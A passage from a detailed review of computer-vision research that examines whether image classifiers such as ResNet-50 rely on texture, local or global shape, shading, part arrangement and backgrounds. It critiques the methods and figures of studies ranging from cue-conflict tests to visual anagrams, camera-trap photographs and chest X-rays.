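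Those cuts are a further problem because they introduce straight edges that belong to no object. To check their effect, the researchers took the lines along the tile borders of a shuffled image and laid them over the original photograph. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with the full shuffle. With a 4 by 4 grid, it scored 81% and 55%. The lines explain a considerable part of the effect but, as the researchers say, not all of it. The lines also interrupt some real contours, so this control does not completely separate the effect of added edges from that of disrupted shape.

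The lines affect some networks much more than others. With the 8 by 8 grid, ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% with the lines alone and 35% with the shuffle. Part of its advantage over the standard ResNet-50 may therefore be that it copes with artificial edges. Modern training often uses photographs with rectangles removed or pasted in from other images, which would make tiled images more familiar. Burgert and colleagues mention this possibility. It makes the rise from 28% to 62% with modern training hard to interpret, because the network may have learned either to use other cues or only to tolerate tiles.

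A fine shuffle therefore doesn't isolate local shape. But it is evidence against the idea that a standard ResNet-50 relies on fine surface detail alone, because the shuffle preserves nearly all of that detail and the network still loses most of its accuracy. The network needs some structure larger than the grain of fur and smaller than a whole animal. This structure may be semantic, such as the edge of an ear, which a person would accept as a reason for "cat", or it may be a curve that happens to be common in photographs of cats.

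### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues applied the same test to ResNet-50 networks that they trained from scratch on other kinds of image. On five sets of satellite and aerial images, smoothing the texture reduced accuracy much more than it did on everyday photographs, and shuffling reduced it less. Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on all five medical sets except the chest X-rays, which had no colour to begin with. Smoothing had a moderate effect on images of tissue and blood cells, but little effect on photographs of retinas and skin lesions.

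The same design therefore came to depend on different cues when trained on different data, which is evidence against a texture bias built into convolution itself. Relying on texture is also not necessarily a fault. A pattern of furrows is a good reason to label an image "farmland", just as a pattern of cells is a good reason to label one "honeycomb". Colour in a tissue sample could be a sign of disease or a tint from a particular laboratory's stain, and a pathologist would accept only the first as evidence. Converting the image to greyscale removes both, so the resulting loss of accuracy does not show which one the network used.

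### What a ratio hides

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both the images and the score used in the original test. Suppose one network matches the shape class in 8% of images and the texture class in 2%, while another matches them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, since 8 / (8 + 2) = 80 / (80 + 20), even though the first network recognises one of the two cues in only 10% of images and the second does so in all of them. A network's shape bias can also rise because it gets worse at recognising texture, even if it gets no better at using shape.

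In the cue-conflict test, CNNs often give an answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. On average, the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested matched the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 30%, even when they could choose only from the test's own categories. The score therefore excluded at least half of their answers. When the networks could give any of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, the figures fell to 4% for shape and 21% for texture.

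People had trouble with the images too. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name the shape class and the texture class of cue-conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree no more often than chance), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. In the original experiment, people had recognised nearly all the texture pictures before style transfer, so combining the textures with other shapes must have made many of them hard to recognise. Some of the people who answered "cat" may have done so because they never recognised the elephant's skin, rather than because they preferred shape to texture.

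As a replacement, Kim and colleagues created a set of 6,000 images called REFINED-BIAS. It has ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. The shape images show an object's contours as white lines on black. To make the texture images, the researchers cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them so no outline remained. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly.

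The new score also gives credit for near misses. For each cue, the network's sensitivity is

S = (1 / N) × Σ (1 / rᵢ),

where N is the number of images and rᵢ is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all possible labels for image i. A correct label in first place contributes 1, in second place 1/2, and in hundredth place 1/100. The texture preference is the sensitivity to texture divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. Networks whose design limits them to patches 9 pixels wide score 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, which is reassuring, since such a network cannot respond to a long contour.

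On these images, Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the old images. The sensitivities in their appendix, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give a preference of 0.50. By either figure, ResNet-50 relies about equally on shape and texture.

The appendix also shows that the old score can be misleading. One modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's sensitivity to shape from 0.56 to 0.83, while its shape bias on the old test fell from 22% to 21%. Another ResNet-50, trained to resist faint pixel changes designed to cause errors, had a shape bias of 74% on the old test, but its sensitivity to shape was only 0.43, lower than the standard network's. The use of a ratio only partly explains this second result. The same kind of ratio applied to the new images gives a shape preference of about 46%, so the two sets of images must be measuring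 different abilities.

REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its images contain one cue at a time, so no cues compete, and "preference" means that a network recognises one kind of image better than the other. ResNet-50's 0.49 means that it recognises things like hourglasses from their contours about as well as things like strawberries from their surface. The balance could be different with other categories. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive categories, the networks with shape-focused training no longer showed a clear shift towards shape.

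The researchers defend their test partly on the grounds that its results match what they expected. They compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 and found that every type of training they expected to increase the preference for shape did so on their images. The cue-conflict test did not detect the increase for two of these types, and the tests by Tartaglini and colleagues and by Burgert and colleagues did not show the expected pattern either. This match is good evidence for their test only if the training really has the expected effect, which such tests are partly meant to find out. The two types were also represented by only three networks each, so the cue-conflict test could easily have shown a real difference that failed to reach statistical significance.

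### Shading and solid form

The filled silhouettes and the contour drawings both lack shading, which shows how a solid object's surface curves. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the lack of shading makes networks look more dependent on texture than they are.

They took 100 computer models of objects in ten categories, rendered each from 12 directions, and covered each view with 100 different textures. This produced 120,000 shaded images and a matching unshaded set, in which the texture filled a flat silhouette. The background was black, so the texture never extended beyond the object.

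Without shading, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture bias of 44%, meaning that 44% of the answers that matched either cue matched the texture. With shading, the bias was 31%. In both cases, the answers matched shape more often than texture, and the bias was far below the 78% in the original cue-conflict test. A ResNet-50 trained on both stylised and ordinary images had only a slightly lower texture bias, at 42% without shading and 28% with it.

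The networks were still poor at recognising the shapes. Five networks, including two transformers, correctly named the shape in an average of 35% of images without shading and 46% with it. People scored 87% and 92%. People were told whether to name the shape or the texture, while each network produced a single label, but Cutler and colleagues point out that this difference cannot explain the gap. Without shading, the networks' labels matched the shape or the texture in only about 61% of images, so the networks would have scored below people's 87% even if every texture answer had counted as a shape answer. People answered by pressing keys and still named shapes much better than textures (87% against 56%), so their advantage with shape does not depend on having silhouettes as answer buttons.

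Cutler and colleagues then compared typical views, such as an elephant in profile, with views from behind or other awkward angles. Shading raised people's accuracy on awkward views from 85% to 94%, but made no difference on typical views, where accuracy was 95% with or without it. The networks gained 12 percentage points on typical views and 8 on awkward ones. The researchers infer that people use shading to work out an object's solid form, while for networks it is one more surface pattern that makes the image look like their training photographs.

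That is a reasonable interpretation, but people were already so accurate on typical views that shading could help them only a little, whereas the networks had room to improve on all views. To show that shading really helps people less on typical views, researchers would need harder typical views, on which people make more mistakes.

The researchers also retrained only the final layer of a transformer, leaving its earlier features unchanged. Its accuracy in naming the shapes of shaded objects rose from 62% to 97.7%. The training and the test used the same 100 object models, so this result is weak evidence of how well the transformer would do on new objects. But the result does show that a network can contain information about shape and give it too little weight in its answer, so a low shape score when shape and texture conflict does not prove that the information is missing.

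### Do networks and people register the same textures?

People and networks may differ in what they respond to as "texture", not only in how much they rely on it. De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) give reason to think so in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*. They compared VGG-19, a CNN similar to VGG-16, with three transformers, using the same 5,640 texture pictures as Hoak and McDaniel. They made three artificial versions of each picture, ranging from simple black-and-white patterns to colourful textures that look much like the original.

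To compare two networks, the researchers found each picture's nearest neighbour in one network's activations and checked how highly that neighbour ranked in the other's. The transformers agreed well with one another on every type of texture. VGG-19 agreed with them on photographs of objects, less so on the original textures, and very little on the artificial ones.

In the human part of the study, 51 people saw three grey textures for a fifth of a second and picked the odd one out. Two were of one type, such as original photographs, and the third was of another. The transformers' activations predicted people's performance better than VGG-19's did. So a CNN may rely heavily on texture but respond to different properties of it than people notice. If someone explains a network's answer by pointing to "the fur", a reader may picture something other than what affected the answer.

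The evidence for this is still thin. The study includes only one CNN, and the textures in the human experiment all came from a single category, "braided". The most realistic artificial textures may also have put VGG-19 at a disadvantage, because the researchers generated them by matching VGG-19's activation statistics. Such images could be unusually close to the originals for that network but easier for people to tell apart. The transformers were also trained on different data and for different tasks, so their design may not be the reason they are closer to people.

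### Preference and dependence

The titles of the first two studies in this dispute contradict each other, but most of their measurements do not. An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose that in a photograph of a cat, the shape adds 2 points to the score for "cat" and the fur adds 3, while the strongest competing label has 1 point. If we remove the fur, "cat" still wins by 2 to 1. If we remove the shape, it wins by 3 to 1. The network therefore doesn't depend on either cue alone. If we instead replace the fur with elephant skin that adds 3 points to "elephant", then "elephant" wins by 3 to 2. This network would show a preference for texture in a cue-conflict test, yet lose no accuracy in a suppression test. In a harder photograph, where a competing label has 4 points, removing either cue would change the answer.

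Suppressing a cue can therefore fail to show that the network uses it, if another cue is sufficient on its own. Burgert and colleagues reduced this risk by weakening two cues at a time when testing networks trained on everyday photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained intact, lower when only texture did, and close to zero when only colour did. This supports their view that shape matters more than texture on such photographs, although the cues were again weakened by unequal amounts.

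Some claims do conflict, because ResNet-50 prefers texture on some images but not on others, so its texture bias is not a fixed property. The share of its choices that go to texture is 98% when Tartaglini and colleagues compare stylised images with full backgrounds, 78% in the original labelling test, about 50% on the separate cues of REFINED-BIAS, and 31% on shaded objects. The scores are not all calculated in the same way, but the 78% and the 31% were calculated with the same formula, and the images account for much of the difference. The comparison with people is much better supported, since people named shapes more accurately than the networks did and lost less accuracy when any cue was weakened.

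The rest of the disagreement is largely about whether local shape counts as texture or as shape. Geirhos and colleagues hypothesized that texture matters more to CNNs than *global* shape. The suppression results for the standard ResNet-50 are compatible with this, since it lost about 20% of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed and about 17% under the coarse shuffle. The large loss came under the fine shuffle, and Burgert and colleagues attribute it to local shape. But under the original definition, small shapes can be part of a texture if they repeat across the image. A network that responds to bottle necks wherever they occur would therefore count as using texture in the first study and local shape in the second.

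## Does the arrangement of an object's parts matter to a network?

A network that responds to bottle necks wherever they occur would score a bottle and a heap of its pieces about the same. Studies from 2018 to 2022 suggested that CNNs behave almost this way. In a 2025 test, some newer networks were far more sensitive to arrangement, but a standard ResNet-50 was not.

### Labels from small patches

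Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified ResNet-50 to find out how much accuracy a network loses if it cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts. They replaced most of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which combine the responses at one position without using its neighbours. This limits the receptive field in the last layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. They called these networks BagNets, after older "bag-of-features" methods that counted the local features in an image without recording their positions.

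A BagNet turns each patch xₚ into a list of 2,048 features, f(xₚ), and multiplies these by the weights w꜀ for class c to get the patch's evidence for that class. The class score is the average over all N patches:

score꜀ = (1 / N) × Σₚ w꜀ · f(xₚ).

As in the earlier example of rearranged patches, the average is the same wherever the patches lie. Each patch also contributes the same evidence whatever else is in the image. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five loose wheels would therefore be stronger evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a complete bicycle.

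BagNets were still fairly accurate. Their top five guesses included the correct label for 80.5% of images with 17-pixel patches, which is about as often as AlexNet's did, and for 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) report in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that the first guess was correct for 41% of images with 9-pixel patches, 55% with 17-pixel patches and 61% with 33-pixel patches. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

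Some of the patches that provided the most evidence showed semantic patterns, such as a flamingo's beak, but others did not. The strongest evidence for "tench", a large fish, often came from fingers against a greenish background, because people in the training photographs hold the fish up. For "groom", it came from the place where the suit meets the neck.

BagNets can predict many ImageNet labels without using the arrangement of parts beyond a small patch. Arrangement within a patch can still matter, since a patch 33 pixels wide may contain a whole eye. Ordinary CNNs could use larger arrangements, and the BagNet results do not rule out that they do.

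### Do ordinary networks also add up patches?

Brendel and Bethge therefore looked for the same behaviour in ordinary networks. When they scrambled photographs into textures, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scrambling method preserves statistics of a VGG network's activations, and so keeps the features such a network responds to. The researchers note that the method does not work for ResNets.

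The researchers' second test hid parts of each image instead of scrambling it. They covered about a quarter of the image with separate squares of uniform colour, first one at a time and then all together, and measured how well the sum of the individual drops in score predicted the drop with all the squares in place. If a network simply adds up evidence from separate places, and hiding either wheel of a bicycle lowers the score by 2 points, then hiding both should lower it by 4. If the network depends on how the two wheels are arranged, hiding either one might lower the score by 3 points and hiding both might still lower it by only 3, because one missing wheel already spoils the arrangement.

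In VGG-16, squares more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction, so they depend at least somewhat on combinations of distant regions. However, the measure was a correlation, which can miss some interactions because it would be perfect even if the joint loss were always exactly half the sum of the individual losses.

### Silhouettes with the parts in the wrong place

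Psychologists had meanwhile been testing networks with silhouettes. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) concluded that networks become sensitive to shape when they learn to recognise objects in photographs. Baker, Lu and colleagues asked whether this sensitivity extends to whole shapes in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). They tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on several kinds of image that people could easily name. The table gives the results for VGG-19, the better of the two.

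| Type of image | Number of images | Correct shape label among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette filled with another object's texture | 40 | 8 |
| Glass figurine | 20 | 2 |
| Outline drawing | 40 | 2 |
| Black silhouette | 40 | 20 |

VGG-19 correctly labelled half of the black silhouettes, so it must have used their contours. It recognised 13 of 20 man-made objects but only 7 of 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that tools have distinctive local contours, such as the claw of a hammer, while animals differ more in their proportions. Colour also mattered, as VGG-19 correctly labelled only 7 of the same 40 silhouettes in white on black and 9 in red on white.

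The researchers then altered six silhouettes that VGG-19 had labelled correctly. In one version, they rearranged the parts but kept most of the local contours. The network's top five labels still included the correct one for five of the six images, and it labelled the sixth, a shirt, "sweatshirt". Ten people who saw the images for one second named about a quarter of them correctly (the paper gives both 23% and 28%). In the other version, the researchers kept the overall shape but gave the edges a sawtooth pattern. People named 92% of these correctly, while VGG-19's top five labels never included the correct one. Its guesses included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, presumably because the jagged edges resembled curly fur.

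Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks do not represent global shape at all, which is too strong for an experiment with six images. VGG-19 gave the correct label 2.26 times as much probability, on average, when the silhouettes were intact, a difference that the top-five criterion hides. The human score may also understate what people recognised, because one person described the scrambled violin as pieces of a broken guitar. That person was nearly right about the parts and also indicated that they were in the wrong places, which the network cannot do with any of its 1,000 labels.

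Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, used a subtler change. They cut animal silhouettes across the middle, mirrored the lower half and rejoined the halves, so that an animal's head might end up above its hind legs. These figures, which they called "Frankensteins", confused people but not CNNs, according to eeDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*. AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022) reports that making the networks' training or design more brain-like did not make them sensitive to configuration. Elder suspected that this would require networks to learn a broader range of tasks than naming categories.

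Mirroring half of a shape keeps nearly all the local contours, and the mirrored half should not be unfamiliar in itself, because animals in photographs face both ways. However, mirroring doesn't change a symmetrical shape, and Doshi and colleagues add that plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences in how parts are arranged.

### Training for shape

These networks may have ignored global shape only because texture was so useful in training. Repainting the training photographs in random styles makes texture useless and raises a network's shape bias. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tested whether a ResNet-50 trained this way encodes an object's whole shape. They froze its weights and trained a small add-on network to use the last layer's activations to mark which pixels belonged to the object. If the activations contain the complete silhouette, the add-on should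 be able to trace it.

The shape-trained network did not need an object's full outline to label it correctly. In one example, it recognised a repainted picture as "bird", but the add-on could recover only part of the bird's silhouette. Training for shape had still clearly helped. The researchers scored each result by overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. Averaged over object and background, the overlap on repainted pictures was 60% for the shape-trained network and 46% for an ordinary ResNet-50. When a second add-on also had to assign the right class to every pixel, the scores were 26% and 9%.

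The standard ResNet-50 did much better on ordinary photographs. Its overlap was 79.8%, close to the 82.2% that the same design reached when the researchers trained all of it to trace objects. The standard network therefore retains most of the silhouette, which is evidence against the idea that CNNs discard global shape. But the add-on can build up a silhouette piece by piece, marking fur here and a paw there, without anything in the network representing how the pieces fit together. The result also doesn't show that the silhouette affects the label.

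Islam and colleagues also estimated how many of the last layer's 2,048 units encode shape, by checking which ones responded similarly to the same picture in two styles. Their estimates were 349 for the standard network and 536 for the shape-trained one. The same method gives 276 for the BagNet with 9-pixel patches, although no unit in it can respond to anything larger than 9 pixels. So most of the "shape" this method counts could be very local.

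### One set of patches, two animals

The earlier tests either damaged the object or removed its surface. Doshi and colleagues wanted intact, recognisable images that differ only in how their parts are arranged, so they made visual anagrams, pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square patches form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

They made them with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step to fit a text description. Each step goes as follows:

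1. The model estimates which noise to remove so that the current image looks more like a wolf.
2. The program rearranges the image's 16 patches into the second order, and the model estimates which noise to remove so that this version looks more like an elephant.
3. The program moves the second estimate back into the first order, adds the two estimates together and uses the sum to update the image.

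Over many steps, the image comes to fit both descriptions. The prompts asked for a painting in a simple black paint texture on a grey background, so no animal has its natural fur or skin.

The test has 72 such pairs, with nine possible animals. A network earns a point only if it names both pictures in a pair correctly. The share of pairs for which it does so is its configural shape score:

score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ [both pictures in pair i correct],

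where N is the number of pairs and the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Someone guessing at random would get both right in 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 of pairs, or about 1.2%. A network that used only the contents of the separate patches would do even worse. It would have to give the same answer to both pictures, so it could get half of the pictures right and still score zero.

Rearranging patches also changes the image along the seams between them, and a network might recognise the animals from those small regions. BagNets, which can respond only to small regions, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the seams alone are not enough to recognise the animals.

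### Results for 86 networks

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks, including CNNs and vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into small patches and describes each with a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention updates each list with a weighted mixture of the others. This lets the transformer combine distant patches from the first layer on, whereas a CNN's receptive field grows gradually.

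| Network | Training | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 (CNN) | ImageNet labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | ImageNet labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 (transformer) | images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (transformer) | images with captions | 77.8% |

The highest scores approached those of people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. Because a point requires two correct answers, the score exaggerates differences between networks. If a network's two answers were independent, scores of 16.7% and 77.8% would correspond to naming about 41% and about 88% of single pictures correctly, which is still a large gap.

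Networks that label ordinary photographs about equally well can differ greatly in their sensitivity to arrangement, so accuracy does not explain the difference. On ImageNet, the ViT-B/16 trained on labels reached 76.4% accuracy and the SigLIP version 75.0%, yet SigLIP's configural shape score was more than three times as high.

Shape bias is also a poor substitute for this test. Training on repainted photographs, training to resist faint adversarial changes, and keeping only the most active units in each layer all raised networks' shape bias considerably, but raised their configural shape scores modestly or not at all. Across all the networks, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. A network can come to prefer contours to texture and still use only fragments of those contours, which is consistent with the partial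 bird that Islam and colleagues found.

The test used only 72 pairs, but the researchers repeated it with 1,440 and found almost the same scores (a correlation of 0.99). The larger set has the same black paint and probably the same quirks of the image generator, so it does not show that the results hold for other kinds of images.

### Why do some transformers do better?

The two versions of ViT-B/16 have essentially the same design, so being a transformer is not enough for a high score. A high score doesn't require captions either, since DINOv2 had none during its main training. In that training, one network receives small crops of an image and must match the output of another network that receives large crops. Doshi and colleagues think that this rewards a network for relating parts to the whole, and that captions have a similar effect because they describe the entire image. However, these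 networks were also trained on different image datasets, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the data.

How a transformer represents position also matters. The standard ViT-B/16 adds a separate learned code for each position in the image. Variants that represent the distance and direction between two patches scored between 39% and 53%, although they too learned from labels. If their training was otherwise the same, a better way of representing position can more than double the score without training on captions.

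The researchers blocked some of the attention in DINOv2 to find out whether the high scores depend on links between distant patches. DINOv2 divides an image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. In one layer at a time, the researchers let each patch draw only on patches at most one or two steps away, or only on patches farther away. The separate list of numbers used to collect information for the final label could still draw on everything.

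Restricting the middle layers to nearby patches sharply lowered the configural shape score, while restricting them to distant patches made little difference. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the network recognises the anagrams by combining information over long distances, mainly in its middle layers.

However, a patch in the middle of the grid has only 13 of the 256 patches within two steps, including itself, so the first restriction removes about 95% of its connections and the second about 5%. The first could do more harm for that reason alone. But it changed the ViT-B/16 trained on labels less, which suggests that the number of connections is not the whole explanation. "Long-range" also begins at three steps, or 42 pixels, which is less than a fifth of the image's width. The experiment therefore shows that DINOv2 needs information from beyond a patch's immediate neighbourhood, which could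 still be less than the whole animal.

### What this means for CNNs

ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, well above chance and above the BagNets, so it does not treat an image purely as a bag of small patches. This fits the shuffling experiments, in which it lost some but not most of its accuracy when photographs were cut into nine tiles. Similarly, in every layer its activations were more alike for two pictures made of the same patches than for two pictures of the same animal made of different patches. In EVA-CLIP, a transformer trained with captions, this order reversed in the later layers, where activations depended on the animal and no longer on the shared patches.

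The evidence so far supports the claim that CNNs trained on ImageNet labels in the standard way make little use of large-scale arrangement, but it doesn't establish that convolution is the cause. Although all the highest scorers are transformers, the 86 networks include no CNN trained with captions or with DINOv2's method. Such a CNN might also score well.

A network with a high score can use arrangement when the patches contain no other useful information. But an ordinary photograph of an elephant also shows its skin, and SigLIP might rely on the skin as heavily as ResNet-50 does.

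The anagrams also don't show whether any network composes an object from parts that people would name. Doshi and colleagues say their test targets whole objects and does not probe this. Rearranging the patches changes everything larger than a patch, including the outline, the proportions and the parts themselves. A trunk, for example, may exist only when two particular patches meet. A network could therefore pass the test by responding to the trunk alone, or to the overall outline, without representing that a trunk belongs on a head. Testing whether a network represents how parts are arranged would require moving one part while keeping it intact, as in Biederman's example, where moving a cup's handle from the side to the top turns the cup into a pail.

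## How far does the background decide the answer?

An object's surroundings can change its label even when the object is in full view. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the labels that a commercial image-labelling service gave to three photographs of cows. For cows on an Alpine pasture, the service gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99. For two photographs of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

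To measure how much a network relies on the background, researchers cut out objects, paste them onto other backgrounds and compare the network's accuracy before and after. They use many objects because a few hand-picked photographs prove little. But pasting leaves rough edges and mismatched lighting, which can lower accuracy whatever the new background shows. A good test therefore includes a control, in which researchers paste the objects in the same way onto backgrounds that suit them.

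### Removing the object and swapping the scene

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) designed the best-known test of this kind in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped many ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) and made seven altered versions of the photographs. With nine classes, random guessing is right 11% of the time. The table shows how a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs of the nine classes did on each version.

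| Version of the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from one fixed wrong class | 71.2% |
| Object alone on black | 84.1% |
| Background, with the object's silhouette in black | 55.8% |
| Background, with a strip of scenery copied over the object | 43.6% |
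| Background, with a black rectangle over the object | 34.0% |

Comparing the second and third rows gives the fairest measure of reliance on the background, because both use objects pasted in the same way, but the background agrees with the label only in the second. The difference is 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 percentage points. The first drop, from 96.3% to 89.9%, probably comes mostly from the pasting.

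A ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes depended less on the background. Its accuracy fell 6 points between the same two versions, from 82.3% to 76.3%, and it labelled 17.8% of the images correctly when the object was missing. The gap for other ImageNet-trained networks was 8 to 14 points. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the ImageNet-trained networks did better. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and using more photographs of the same classes hardly changed it.

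Backgrounds contain a lot of information about the label. Networks trained on backgrounds alone labelled about 40 to 50% of images correctly, even when tested on ordinary photographs. Some of this accuracy may come from the size of the area covering the object, which shows roughly how big the object was. A network trained only on objects against black still labelled about 23% of the background-only images correctly.

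Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. A single insect background made it label 52% of the other objects "insect". These worst cases show how easily someone could fool the network on purpose, but not how often an ordinary background misleads it. The researchers found that the background caused an error in only about 3% of unaltered photographs.

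Their estimate that a network needs the background for 35% of images also requires caution. It counts images that the network labelled correctly in the original but not when the object was placed on a random background. The network, which was trained on a smaller set of photographs, scored 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% on backgrounds from the same class and 53.6% on random ones. So 12 of the 32 percentage points it lost on random backgrounds were also lost when the new background came from the correct class.

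More accurate ImageNet networks were better at guessing the label from the background alone, but they also tended to lose less accuracy when the background did not match the object. Their higher accuracy therefore did not come only from exploiting backgrounds.

### Animals at new camera sites

Testing a network on photographs from new places shows the mistakes it makes in real use, not just those that pasted images can provoke. Beery and colleagues used photographs from camera traps, which biologists fix in one spot to take pictures when something warm or moving passes. The background at each site hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the view.

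The researchers selected 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained Inception-v3, a CNN pretrained on ImageNet, on images from ten of the sites, then tested it on images taken on other days at the same sites and on images from nine new sites. The network chose among 15 animal classes, such as bobcat and coyote.

| Input | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
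| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removed most of the background and halved the gap in error between familiar and new sites, from 22 points to 11. But even on cropped images, the error was more than twice as high at new sites as at familiar ones, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. The cameras differed in lighting, type of flash and angle, which change how the animal itself looks. A rectangular crop also leaves some background around the animal.

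More pictures from the same ten sites did not solve the problem. When Beery and colleagues used all the available training images instead of half, accuracy on cropped images from new sites rose only from 83.0% to 83.4%.

The mix of species also differed from site to site, so a network that recognises a particular clearing can guess which animal is likely to be there, even if nothing about the clearing suggests that animal. Such a guess does not help at other sites. The overall mix was similar at the familiar and the new sites, so a change in how common each species was probably does not explain the loss.

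### Pneumonia at another hospital

A network can recognise a hospital in the same way. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a CNN on X-rays from two institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health.

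The researchers measured the network's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University, which had supplied no training data.

A CNN could also identify which of the two institutions an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every patient from the other institution would give an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. Within either institution, the same ranking would be no better than chance, because all the patients would tie.

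To test whether the network relied on this, the researchers varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two institutions while keeping the overall rate the same. Large differences improved the network's results at those institutions but not at Indiana. This result is stronger evidence than the drop in AUC, which could also reflect differences in the patients or in how the X-rays were labelled. Indiana also had only a few dozen cases of pneumonia, so the figure of 0.815 is imprecise.

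The cues that identify the hospital may include the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient and the way a scanner processes the whole image. Cropping the X-ray to the lungs would remove the markers but not the effects of processing. "Background" here means anything that reveals where the image came from, including properties of the pixels that show the lungs.

### Which backgrounds do the most harm?

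Xiao and colleagues compared matching backgrounds with mismatched ones, but some mismatches are larger than others. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, combined 1,137 backgrounds with objects from over 900 ImageNet classes and arranged the combinations by degree of mismatch. They began with the weights that a network uses to calculate its class scores. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the lists of weights for classes i and j, the distance between the classes is

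Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (|uᵢ| |uⱼ|).

The distance is 0 when the two lists are proportional, meaning that the same features count for both classes, and grows as the lists differ more. The researchers rescaled these distances and averaged them over ten networks. They defined the distance between an object and a background as the distance between the object's class and the class of the object originally in that scene.

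Accuracy declined as the distance grew in all 35 models the researchers tested, including CNNs and transformers. It was about 9 to 19 points lower for the most distant combinations than for the closest. The decline persisted when they accounted for the object's size and position and for visible edges around it. When they removed the object, six representative models still gave its exact label for 13.3% of images on average, far more than chance.

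The paper's "semantic distance" mostly measures how classifiers separate classes. Distances based on WordNet or on the class names produced differently shaped curves. With some backgrounds, accuracy rose instead of falling as the objects became less related to the scene. This happened more often in places shaped by people than in natural scenes, and Bersch and colleagues do not know why.

The effect also depends on the object. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and compared each combination with the same objects on plain grey. Across 20 classifiers, accuracy on aeroplanes was 51 points lower against buildings than on grey, and 44 points lower against grass, but only 4 points lower against clouds. Accuracy on dogs never changed by more than about 2 points.

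Li then used these 20 classifiers to choose the hardest way of giving each object a different background, and tested it on other classifiers with new photographs. Mean accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random pairings. This average covers the 14 classifiers that did almost equally well when Li pasted objects back onto their own backgrounds, so pasting alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Most of the difference came from two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Many networks therefore share some background effects, but a single average is a poor guide to the effect on any particular object.

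### Small objects and objects in the corner

The object in an ImageNet photograph is usually near the centre and takes up about half of the image on average. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested what happens when the object is smaller or off-centre. They cut out the rectangle around each object, filled the hole with artificial scenery, and pasted a shrunken copy of the rectangle into the centre or the top right corner. The background was either the object's own or a random one. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scored 80.2% on the original photographs.

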